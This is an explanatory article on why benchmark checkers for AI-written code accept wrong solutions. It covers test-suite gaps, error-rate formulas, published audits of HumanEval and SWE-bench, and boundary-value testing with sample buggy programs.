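# How benchmarks guard against wrong solutions that an automatic checker accepts

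## How an automatic checker reaches a verdict

An automatic checker is a program that decides whether to accept a submitted solution to a task. Programming contests use checkers to mark submissions without a human reader, and researchers have adopted the method to measure AI systems. Many of their benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, consist of programming problems. An AI system writes a program, the benchmark runs it on test inputs, and a checker compares the output with the right answers. Other checkers compare a final number or verify a mathematical proof. The method takes little effort and is repeatable, but a checker tests a solution on only a limited set of inputs, so a solution that fails on some other input can be accepted and count towards the score.

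The wrong solutions at issue here are honest mistakes; programs that tamper with the grader are a different problem and call for different defences.

### The parts of a checking system

Suppose a language model submits a short program that is meant to print the position of the largest value in a list of up to 200,000 integers. If several values tie for largest, the program should print the smallest of their positions. Positions start from 0, so the answer for [3, 1, 2] is 0.

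The task statement defines a legal input, which here is between 1 and 200,000 integers, each between minus one billion and one billion. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), the rules for judging at the International Collegiate Programming Contest, guarantee contestants that every test follows the format and limits in the statement. This guarantee is enforced by a validator, a program that checks whether a test input is legal. For this task, it would count the integers and check that each is in range. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for bundling a contest problem with everything needed to mark it, requires at least one validator and specifies that every validator is run on every input file.

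The problem setters then write the test inputs, usually a few public samples and a larger secret set. They also write a reference solution, a program they trust, and typically run it on each input to produce the expected answer. If the reference solution gives a wrong output, that output becomes the expected answer.

The submission then runs once per test, under time and memory limits. Kattis derives the time limit from programs that the setters supply. By default, the limit must be at least twice the running time of the slowest program that should pass, and the fastest program that should time out must take at least 1.5 times the limit. If the slowest correct program takes 0.6 seconds, the limit must be at least 1.2 seconds, which the default rule rounds up to 2. Every program that should time out must then take at least 3 seconds.

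The last step is to compare outputs. The default checker in the Kattis format splits the submission's output and the stored answer at white space and compares them piece by piece, ignoring case unless the setters choose otherwise. For decimal numbers, the setters can switch on a tolerance ε. The checker then accepts a submitted value s against an answer a if |s − a| ≤ ε (absolute tolerance) or |s − a| ≤ ε|a| (relative tolerance). The tolerance also applies to whole numbers, which is easy to overlook. In the position task, a relative tolerance of 0.00001 permits a difference of just under 2, so 199,999 would pass for 199,998 however good the test inputs were.

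Tasks with several right answers need a purpose-built checker. In a tutorial on the contest site Codeforces, the user Zlobober explains that such a program reads the test input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer, then returns one of a few verdicts. The verdict "fail" means that the checker has broken down or that the jury's answer is wrong or worse than the contestant's.

The submission's overall verdict combines the results of the individual tests. In the Kattis format, a pass-fail submission is "accepted" if it passes every test; otherwise the verdict is a wrong answer, a crash or a time-out. ICPC tells contestants that "Accepted" means the submission was correct. That is a reasonable way to decide a contest, but the verdict shows only that the program gave acceptable output, within the limits, on the inputs in the test suite.

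### Four wrong programs and six tests

A correct program for the position task fits in a few lines:

```
best = 0
for i in range(1, n):
    if a[i] > a[best]:
        best = i
print(best)
```

Here are four ways to get it wrong, all of them ordinary slips:

- The *zero-start* program keeps the largest value so far in a variable that begins at 0, and begins with position 0 as its answer.
- The *last-tie* program has ≥ where the correct one has >, so a later equal value replaces an earlier one.
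- The *short-loop* program stops one step early and skips the final element.
- The *all-pairs* program counts, for each position, how many values in the whole list exceed the one there, and prints the first position with a count of zero.

Suppose the suite holds two tests, [3, 1, 2] and [1, 5, 2]. All four programs pass. Both lists are short, contain only positive numbers, have no ties, and do not end with their largest value, so none of the four mistakes has any effect. Adding four more tests changes the result. The long list among them has 200,000 values, all 1 except for a 2 in the next-to-last place.

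| Test | Right answer | Zero-start | Last-tie | Short-loop | All-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 5, 2] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [-4, -2, -9] | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [7, 7, 1] | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 | **1** | 2 |
| 200,000 values | 199,998 | 199,998 | 199,998 | 199,998 | **too slow** |

The details of each test matter. On [-4, -2, -9], no value exceeds 0, so the zero-start program never updates its answer and prints 0. If the tester had written [-2, -4, -9], the right answer would also have been 0 and the mistake would have gone undetected. The all-pairs program has no logical errors, but on the long list it makes 200,000 × 200,000 comparisons, or 40 billion. That takes 40 seconds at a billion comparisons a second, while the correct program makes only 199,999 comparisons. A long list with its largest value at the front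 would be a weaker test, because a variant of the all-pairs program that stops once it finds a value that no other exceeds would finish almost at once.

Test suites made by experts can have the same gap. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a submission that scored 100 on the official tests for a USA Computing Olympiad problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. After solving the main problem, the program ran a loop whose length was the square of the number of cows sharing a strategy. An AI system looking for weaknesses wrote a test in which all 200,000 cows had the same strategy. The loop grew to 40 billion steps, and the program ran out of time.

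### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

A single failed test proves a program wrong, provided that the input is legal and the expected answer is right. Such an input is called a counterexample. Passing every test doesn't prove that a program is correct. For example, a fifth program tries to handle negative numbers by starting the running maximum at −1,000 instead of 0. It passes all six tests in the table but fails on [-5000, -2000]. If a tester added that list, a program starting at −1,000,000 would pass the enlarged suite and still be wrong for lists of even lower numbers.

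A test suite can rule out every wrong solution only if it contains every legal input, and there are too many to run. With integers between minus one billion and one billion, there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ lists of length two alone, and running a billion of them per second would take more than 120 years. Proving a program correct therefore requires reasoning about the program itself. For most benchmark tasks nobody supplies such a proof, so the checker relies on the test suite instead.

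*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from a real benchmark, which was to remove neighbouring pairs from a list to maximise the sum of their differences. Two programs had passed every test in the suite. On a new valid list of seven numbers, one printed 159 and the other 167, so at least one had to be wrong. No legal sequence of removals reaches 167. The second program got that total because it did not enforce the rule that the members of a pair must be neighbours when they are removed.

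Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much. In an example from *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026), a program had to maintain two lists and sometimes copy one onto the other. Instead of copying, it made both names refer to the same list, so a later change to one also changed the other. The program passed all 16 generated tests but failed 4 of the 8 trusted ones. To expose the bug, a test has to make a copy, then change one list, then query the other. The 16 generated tests were all distinct, but none of them did those steps in that order.

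### Two kinds of error and their rates

A checker can accept a wrong solution (a false accept), as with all four programs under the two-test suite, or reject a correct one (a false reject). A false reject can happen when a tester without a validator adds an empty list to the tests for the position task. The task statement specifies at least one integer, so a correct program may crash on the empty list, and the checker will then reject it.

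Two rates describe how well a checking system separates right from wrong:

- true positive rate = correct solutions accepted ÷ all correct solutions
- true negative rate = wrong solutions rejected ÷ all wrong solutions

On the four wrong programs, the two-test suite has a true negative rate of 0 percent and the six-test suite 100 percent. Adding the −1,000 program lowers the six-test suite's rate to 80 percent. The rate therefore depends on which wrong programs someone has collected. It should also be read alongside the true positive rate, because a checker that rejects every program has a true negative rate of 100 percent too.

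Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, treat a low true negative rate mainly as a sign of thin test coverage and a low true positive rate mainly as a sign of faulty tests. Computing either rate requires already knowing which solutions are correct, but in practice that knowledge often comes from an earlier checker's verdicts. *CodeHacker* (2026) defines its rates on such labels and interprets a low true positive rate as evidence that new tests have exposed wrong solutions previously labeled "correct". Either interpretation can be right, and deciding between them requires working out the true answer for the disputed input.

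### How the problem came to light

Until about 2021 researchers mostly scored machine-written code by its textual resemblance to a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that two correct programs can look nothing alike, and found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. They released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and counted a program as correct if it passed them. Their measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, then

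pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a; the benchmark score is the average over problems. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. Their model Codex scored 28.8 percent with one attempt per problem. The change from text matching to tests was a clear improvement, but c counts programs that pass, and every false accept is among them.

For *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind took 50 problems from each of several datasets that one of their models had apparently solved, and checked one accepted program per problem by hand. The program was wrong for 30 percent of the problems from HumanEval, 60 percent from APPS, an earlier collection of programming problems, and 62 percent from the raw version of their own dataset, CodeContests. One cause was that Codeforces, the source of many of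 the problems, truncates the tests it displays after about 400 characters, so the large inputs were missing.

The team repaired CodeContests by making small random changes to existing test inputs, keeping a changed input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output on it. They also dropped problems with too few tests or too little variety in the answers. The average number of tests per problem rose from 12.4 to 203.7, and the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones examined fell to 4 percent. Because that is only 2 programs in 50, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. A further 42 percent of the accepted programs were correct in logic but too slow, which small changes to small inputs would rarely reveal.

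In many problems, the repair to CodeContests traded one kind of error for another, the rejection of correct solutions. Wang and colleagues ran validators over the benchmark's 1.18 million generated tests and found that only 67.1 percent were legal inputs. In more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions. The researchers attribute this to the illegal inputs and the lack of purpose-built checkers for tasks with several right answers.

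*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) brought the issue to a wide audience by rebuilding HumanEval's tests. The team's system, EvalPlus, asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem, then altered them automatically to produce about a thousand more. The team also wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems to keep out invalid inputs. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per problem. The original average was 9.6 by the team's count, which includes a few problems with over a hundred random checks each.

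The new tests exposed an error in a program meant to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The program sorted the elements correctly, but its last line converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. HumanEval's original inputs happened not to reveal the error. With the new tests, pass@k across 26 models fell by as much as 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on k. GPT-4's pass rate on a single attempt fell from 88.4 to 76.2 percent, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

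The team also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11 percent of the total. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The reference solution for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999, because its author had left out a pair of brackets. An error like that can make the checker reject correct programs and accept ones that repeat the mistake.

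HumanEval+ remains in use, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) runs all its experiments on it. But such short problems are now largely too easy for models, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) leaves out the original HumanEval because models score almost perfectly on it. Researchers have turned to contest problems and their official tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new tests for 106 problems from the Japanese contest site AtCoder, then ran them on 20,375 submissions that the official tests had accepted. One agent's tests exposed 589 wrong submissions (2.9 percent), and the tests from five agents together exposed 906 (4.4 percent).

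These figures are more trustworthy than most because several independently written accepted solutions had to agree on the expected output, and a validator had to confirm that the failing input was legal. The validator check removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs, more than the number that remained. The remaining number is a minimum, because the team did not look for replacement tests when it dropped a candidate.

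### What "false positive" means in different papers

Papers use "false positive" for different errors, which makes their figures harder to compare. Li and colleagues and *CodeHacker* use it for a wrong program that passes, which is a false accept. Liu and colleagues use it for the opposite error, in which an illegal input makes a correct program look wrong. Xie and colleagues likewise apply it to programs that their tests flagged only because of harmless rounding differences. *X-Coder* (2026) uses it for a wrong expected answer in the test suite; the rate of such errors was 5.27 percent when eight solutions voted on each answer.

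Reported false-positive rates can also have different denominators. If 90 of 100 submissions are wrong, and a checker accepts 10 of those along with all 10 correct ones, its true negative rate is 80/90, so it accepts about 11 percent of wrong solutions. But half of the 20 solutions it accepts are wrong. Either 11 percent or 50 percent could be published as the checker's false-positive rate. The AlphaCode figures of 30, 60 and 62 percent are the share of wrong programs among those accepted, and the true negative rate cannot be calculated from them alone.

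## How often wrong solutions pass, and what that does to scores

A model's score on a pass-fail benchmark is the share of its submissions that the checker accepts. The share that is really correct can be higher or lower, and three quantities determine the gap:

- p is the share of submissions that are correct.
- a is the checker's true positive rate.
- f is its false-accept rate, the share of wrong submissions that it accepts (1 minus the true negative rate).

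Correct submissions contribute p·a to the score. Wrong submissions make up the remaining 1 − p and contribute (1 − p)·f. The measured pass rate m is therefore

m = p·a + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose a model submits 1,000 programs, with p = 0.6, a = 0.98 and f = 0.2. The checker accepts 588 of the 600 correct programs and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, 668 in all, so m = 0.668. The score is 6.8 points too high, and 12 percent of the accepted programs are wrong.

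The size of the error depends on how good the model is. With the same a and f, a model that solves nothing scores 20 percent, while a model that is right 95 percent of the time scores 94.1 percent, slightly below its true rate. The errors cancel when (1 − p)·f = p·(1 − a), here at p ≈ 0.91. Above that point, so few submissions are wrong that false rejects outnumber false accepts, even though this checker is ten times as likely to misjudge a wrong program as a correct one.

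Rearranging the formula recovers the true share from the measured one:

p = (m − f) / (a − f).

In the example, (0.668 − 0.2) / (0.98 − 0.2) = 0.468 / 0.78 = 0.6. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that grade answers.

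The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of a and f. If f could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, a measured 66.8 percent is compatible with a true share between 54 and 65 percent. The closer f is to a, the more the division magnifies any error.

### When the error rates differ between models

If a and f are the same for every model, the checker's errors leave the order of a leaderboard alone. They only shrink the gaps, by the factor a − f, so with the figures above a true lead of 10 points appears as 7.8. But f depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes, and when it differs between models the order can reverse. In this invented example a is 0.98 for both:

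| Model | True share correct | False-accept rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 62.8% |
| B | 55% | 30% | 67.4% |

Model A is five points better, yet model B leads by 4.6.

Differences in f can be even larger. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) checked published HumanEval solutions from 17 models against the original tests, then used the larger HumanEval+ suite to determine which were correct. The false-accept rate ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak open model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o, and it rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.97). A likely reason is that wrong programs from weak models fail on nearly any input, while those from strong models fail only on unusual ones.

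In an earlier paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found on the same benchmark that the accepted solutions of weaker models were more often wrong. This may seem to contradict the finding above, but the two are compatible because f is the share of wrong programs that are accepted, while the paper reports the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right on 10 percent of 1,000 attempts and has f = 0.015. If the checker accepts every correct program, it passes 100 correct programs and about 14 wrong ones, so 12 percent of the accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right on 90 percent of 1,000 attempts and has f = 0.31, the checker passes 900 correct programs and 31 wrong ones, so 3 percent are wrong.

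Better tests have changed real leaderboards. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. On the stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent and its rank from first to fifth.

A fair comparison therefore needs separate error rates for each model, and estimating them adds uncertainty. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately and included the uncertainty in the error rates. The difference between them could then lie anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points, with a 68.5 percent probability that it was positive. When the paper instead allowed each score to be off by up to five points, which can erase a lead of less than ten points, only one of three comparisons kept its sign.

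### Many attempts at one task

An AI system can easily make many attempts at a task, and there are two common ways to use them. A benchmark can report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes. A system can also generate attempts until a checker accepts one, then submit that one. In both cases, every wrong attempt is another chance for a false accept.

If a model cannot solve a task, but the checker accepts each wrong attempt with a probability of 5 percent, the checker will reject 20 independent attempts in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The task therefore looks solved 64 percent of the time. With 100 attempts, this rises to 99.4 percent.

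When the model can sometimes solve the task, true and false accepts compete. Let p now be the chance that a single attempt at this task is correct, so that m is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance that a system ends up submitting a correct solution after N independent attempts, if it picks at random among those accepted:

success = (p·a / m) × (1 − (1 − m)ᴺ).

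The second factor is the chance that the checker accepts anything at all, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the chance that an accepted attempt is correct, which more attempts don't change. It sets a ceiling on success. For a hard task with p = 0.02, a = 0.98 and f = 0.05, the ceiling is 29 percent:

| Attempts | At least one is correct | Checker accepts at least one | System submits a correct one |
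|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 29.9% | 8.5% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 75.9% | 21.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 99.9% | 28.5% |

After 100 attempts, the task almost always looks solved. The attempts usually include a correct program, but the system submits a correct one less than 30% of the time.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of being wrongly accepted. In practice, a model that misreads a task tends to repeat the mistake, and the same tests check it each time. Suppose the average false-accept rate over a set of unsolvable tasks is 5 percent. If every task has that rate, 64 percent of them look solved after 20 attempts. If half the tasks have a rate of 10 percent and the rest have a rate of zero, 44 percent do. If the tests always accept the model's wrong solution on one task in twenty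 and always reject it on the others, 5 percent look solved however many attempts the model makes. With an average rate of 5 percent and 20 attempts, 64 percent is the worst case, as long as the attempts at each task don't influence one another.

Correct solutions cluster in the same way. Iyengar reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96 percent of the time. The real figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model helps less than one might expect, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Using several language models as judges has a similar weakness. On another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

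Attempts can also depend on the checker, because coding agents often run tests, read the failures and revise their code. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe an experiment on 449 repair tasks in which AI-generated tests guided the repairs and withheld tests judged them. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patches, or proposed code changes, 229 passed the generated tests, but 50 of those failed the withheld ones. After rounds of revision, 251 passed and 64 of those failed. The number of accepted patches therefore rose by 22, and the number of wrong ones among them rose by 14. For GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 13. The generated tests still helped to find some good patches, but most of the apparent progress came from false accepts.

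### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on accuracy from repeated attempts at HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, used the original tests to select programs, and judged the selected programs with the extended test suites. Several weaker models could not reach GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts, because even their programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts.

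The researchers then penalized mistakes. A correct submission earned one point, an accepted wrong one lost between zero and eight points, and finding no acceptable program scored zero. With a penalty of four, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted, even though the score ignored computing time. This is because a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was not to attempt the tasks at all.

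These results come from short tasks and older models, and the best number of attempts varied a good deal between models. But the ceiling applies wherever f stays above zero, whatever the tasks or models, so a benchmark designer should want a lower f than a single-attempt score would seem to require.

False rejects matter most when there is only one attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of data from an agent working on SWE-bench Verified, the first patch resolved the issue 32.5 percent of the time. Discarding patches that a language-model checker rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected good patches and the agent could not try again. The same cutoff helped when the agent had more attempts.

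### Wrong patches among the accepted ones

Most published audits of software benchmarks give w, the share of accepted patches that are wrong, rather than f. Knowing w still allows a partial correction, because m·(1 − w) is the share of all submissions that are both correct and accepted. In the opening example, w is 80/668, so the partially corrected score is 0.668 × (1 − 80/668) = 0.588.

SWE-bench, from which SWE-bench Verified derives, grades a patch with tests taken from the original project. Some of these tests fail before the human fix and pass after it, and the others should pass both before and after. Wu and colleagues describe a study, PatchDiff, that re-examined 877 accepted patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. Running all the projects' available developer tests showed that 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) were wrong. At that rate, a score of 50 percent would fall to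 about 46.

The study also generated new inputs and flagged 260 patches that behaved differently from the human fix, 215 of which the developer tests had not caught. A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. The 7.8 percent is therefore best read as a minimum, and the true figure remains very uncertain after the hand inspection.

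*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches by an early agent based on GPT-4, in which 12.75 percent were wrong and still passed. The share seems to be lower on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style problems. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 accepted repairs that differed from the reference solution and submitted them to the official judge of LeetCode, the site the problems came from. The judge rejected four, or 1.85 percent. With so few rejections, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent, and the official judge may also accept some wrong solutions. The paper also cites another sample of 101 solutions with a rate of 6.5 percent. Averaging these figures would make little sense because they come from different tasks, models and standards of correctness.

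Correctness is also a narrower standard than usefulness. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. METR estimated that about half of the passing patches would not have been merged, after adjusting for the reviewers' strictness, since they approved only 68 percent of human patches that the projects had already merged. Reviewers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and rejected other, working patches for poor style. Only the faulty patches are false accepts under a standard of working code, so the result does not mean that the false-accept rate is 50 percent.

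### What "broken" covers

Auditors often report the share of a benchmark's tasks that are broken. "Broken" tasks include both those that cause false rejects, which lower scores, and those that cause false accepts, which raise them.

OpenAI has published two such audits. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. One test suite imported a function called get_annotation, although a correct fix did not need a function with that name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour outside the description. One task described a single defect in a mathematical function, but its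 tests were copied from a larger change and covered three. Another 5.1 percent had other problems.

Nearly all of these flaws cause false rejects, partly because of how the tasks were selected. Tasks that a model often fails are likely to reveal false rejects, but false accepts could also be hiding in tasks that it always passes. The 59.4 percent is 82 of the 138 tasks examined, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The other 362 were not examined. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch on only 1 of 27 issues, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about 19 percent.

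The audit also shows how false rejects can distort a ranking. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software to identify a parameter that the tests required. A model trained on a project's later history can meet requirements that the task doesn't state, so its true positive rate in the formula is higher than that of an equally skilled model without that knowledge.

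OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and a model's attempts. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4 percent of the benchmark) to be broken. A parallel review with five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1 percent).

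The auditors sorted the defects into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand details that the task does not specify. They cause false rejects.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce, which also causes false rejects.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space and the test for two, so following the instructions meant failing.
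- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass. This is the only kind that mainly causes false accepts.

The agent-assisted review found that low test coverage was the main defect in 4.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4 percent. Either figure may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. Another 23 to 25 percent of tasks had other defects, which mostly cause correct solutions to be rejected. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent.

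Some models must still have passed some of the "unsolvable" tasks. The best score on the benchmark had already reached 80.3 percent, but no model could score above about 75 percent if a quarter of the tasks were impossible to pass. The models may have guessed the unstated requirement, recalled it from training or followed hints in the surrounding code.

Estimating a and f requires judging individual submissions, not just counting broken tasks. Datacurve did this for 30 random tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. Ten model configurations each made three attempts per task, and a language model judged the results. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5 percent of the time and rejected correct ones 24 percent of the time, against 0.3 and 1.1 percent for DeepSWE. If these are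 f and 1 − a as defined above, a model with p = 0.6 would score 49 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and 59 percent on DeepSWE, so SWE-Bench Pro would understate the model's ability despite the false accepts. Datacurve has an interest in the outcome, and its judge makes mistakes too, so the direction of the difference is more believable than the exact rates.

### Looking for gaps in the tests

An audit can also start from the tests. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an AI agent carries out tasks through a computer's command line. The benchmark's designers put each task through an average of three hours of human review and had an agent look for ways to cheat. An independent auditor later gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. Fourteen tasks received a 3 and one a 2. The auditor checked these 15 by hand, cleared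 two, lacked the expertise to judge three, and found problems that seemed real in the other ten.

The lowest-rated task asks the agent to recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version. The tests compare the final files but don't check that a merge took place, so they would accept the right files however the agent produced them. Another task asks for a pattern that recognises internet addresses. Its reference solution breaks the instructions by matching some numbers with leading zeros, but no test includes such a number, so a submission with the same mistake passes.

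The model's ratings contained errors as well. For one of the cleared tasks, it reported missing edge cases that the tests did cover, and for the other, it flagged a 90 percent success threshold that the instructions had set. The audit also found a defect that lowers scores. One prompt mentions stealing a neural network's weights, and OpenAI's content filter blocked it before the model could properly attempt the task. The audit gives no estimate of f because it looked for gaps rather than for wrong submissions that had passed through them. It does show that a model can, with little effort, produce a short list of tasks for a person to check.

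Grading the same submissions with more and more of the tests shows more directly how having too few tests affects scores. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the ICPC, which average about 32 official tests each. As the number of tests grew, the score of every model in its plot fell, including strong reasoning models of the time such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

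The fall in scores calls for some caution, because adding tests can't raise the score of a fixed set of programs. Wu and colleagues make this point about test suites in general, and add that whether the newly rejected programs are wrong depends on whether the added tests are right. For OJBench, there is good reason to think that most of these programs are wrong, because the tests come from the contest organisers, and the team discarded problems whose tests rejected contestants' correct programs and left out tasks that need a purpose-built checker. If so, the fall mostly reflects wrong programs that a smaller suite would have accepted. Official suites have gaps too, so scores on the full suite may still be too high.

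The choice of test inputs matters as well as their number. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues generated 64 programs per problem, ran them on a set of inputs and chose the program whose outputs agreed most often with the others. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to clearly better choices than 64 random inputs. Random inputs seldom cover the special cases on which a nearly correct program fails.

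## Boundary errors and the inputs that expose them

Many of these special cases lie at a boundary, where the required behaviour changes or the range of legal inputs ends. A program can be correct for every other input and still fail there. Such mistakes are common because programmers seldom think of examples at the boundary, and tests miss them for the same reason.

### Six kinds of boundary error

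An off-by-one loop runs once too often or once too few. This program should find the largest sum of k neighbouring values in a list of n numbers:

```
best = sum(a[:k])
for i in range(1, n - k):
    best = max(best, sum(a[i:i+k]))
```

Python's `range` stops before its second argument, so the loop never reaches the last group of values, which starts at position n − k. The argument should be n − k + 1. For the list [1, 2, 3] and k = 2, the program returns 3 instead of 5.

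Confusing a strict comparison with a non-strict one can make a program wrong for just one value. If orders of 50 or more ship free, the condition `total > 50` is wrong for a total of 50 and right for every other whole number.

Empty and one-element inputs break code that assumes there is something to compare. The expression `max(a[i+1] - a[i] for i in range(n - 1))` finds the largest step between neighbours in a list, but it crashes on a one-element list, which has no steps. If the task allows such a list, the problem statement has to define the answer for it.

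Zero and negative values can cause errors in ordinary arithmetic. In C++, testing for odd numbers with `x % 2 == 1` fails for −7, because the remainder is −1. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) collects similar errors from code that language models wrote. One function returns a page of a list and computes the starting position as (page − 1) × page size. For page 0 with two items per page, it returns an empty list without an error, although the task's rules call for a check on the page number. Another function, `max(lo, min(x, hi))`, should keep x between two limits. Given a lower limit of 10 and an upper limit of 0, it returns 10 without reporting that the limits are reversed.

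Integer overflow happens when a result is too large for the space reserved for it. A 32-bit signed integer holds values up to 2,147,483,647. In C++, `int area = w * h;` is correct for a square with sides of 46,340 but overflows at 46,341. With sides of 50,000, the result is typically −1,794,967,296.

The last kind uses a legal value to mean "nothing recorded". *Beyond the Verdict* describes a submission to a USA Computing Olympiad problem that asks for an array whose minimum and maximum over certain intervals match given values. In simplified form, the program handled the required minimums like this:

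```
required_min = [0] * (n + 1)
# ... read the constraints and fill in the list ...
for j in range(1, n + 1):
    if required_min[j] != 0:
        apply_minimum(j, required_min[j])
```

The program initially sets the minimum for every position to 0 and later treats 0 as a sign that no minimum applies. But 0 is also a legal minimum. If the array has one element and its minimum must be 0, [0] is a correct answer, yet the program drops the constraint and prints −1, meaning that no valid array exists. A 14-byte input exposes this error. The submission had scored 100 on the official tests, and an AI system found the error by reading the code and noticing that 0 had two meanings. A separate yes-or-no marker for each position would have prevented the error.

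### Testing the limits and the values beside them

Boundary-value analysis is a method for choosing inputs near these points. For each quantity, the tester tries the smallest legal value, the next one up, an ordinary value, the next-to-largest and the largest. If a list can hold between 1 and 200,000 numbers, suitable lengths are 1, 2, about 1,000, 199,999 and 200,000. The tester also tries values at and around thresholds in the task's rules, such as totals of 49, 50 and 51 for the shipping rule.

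A value next to a limit can expose a bug that the limit itself does not. In the program for sums of k values, the largest legal value is k = n. This gives only one group, which the program's first line counts, so the bug doesn't show. At k = n − 1 there are two groups, and the program skips the second.

Some errors appear only when several quantities are extreme together. Suppose the width and height in the overflow example can each be up to 50,000. A test with a width of 50,000 and an ordinary height of 25,000 gives an area of 1.25 billion, which still fits. At that width, the area overflows only if the height is at least 42,950.

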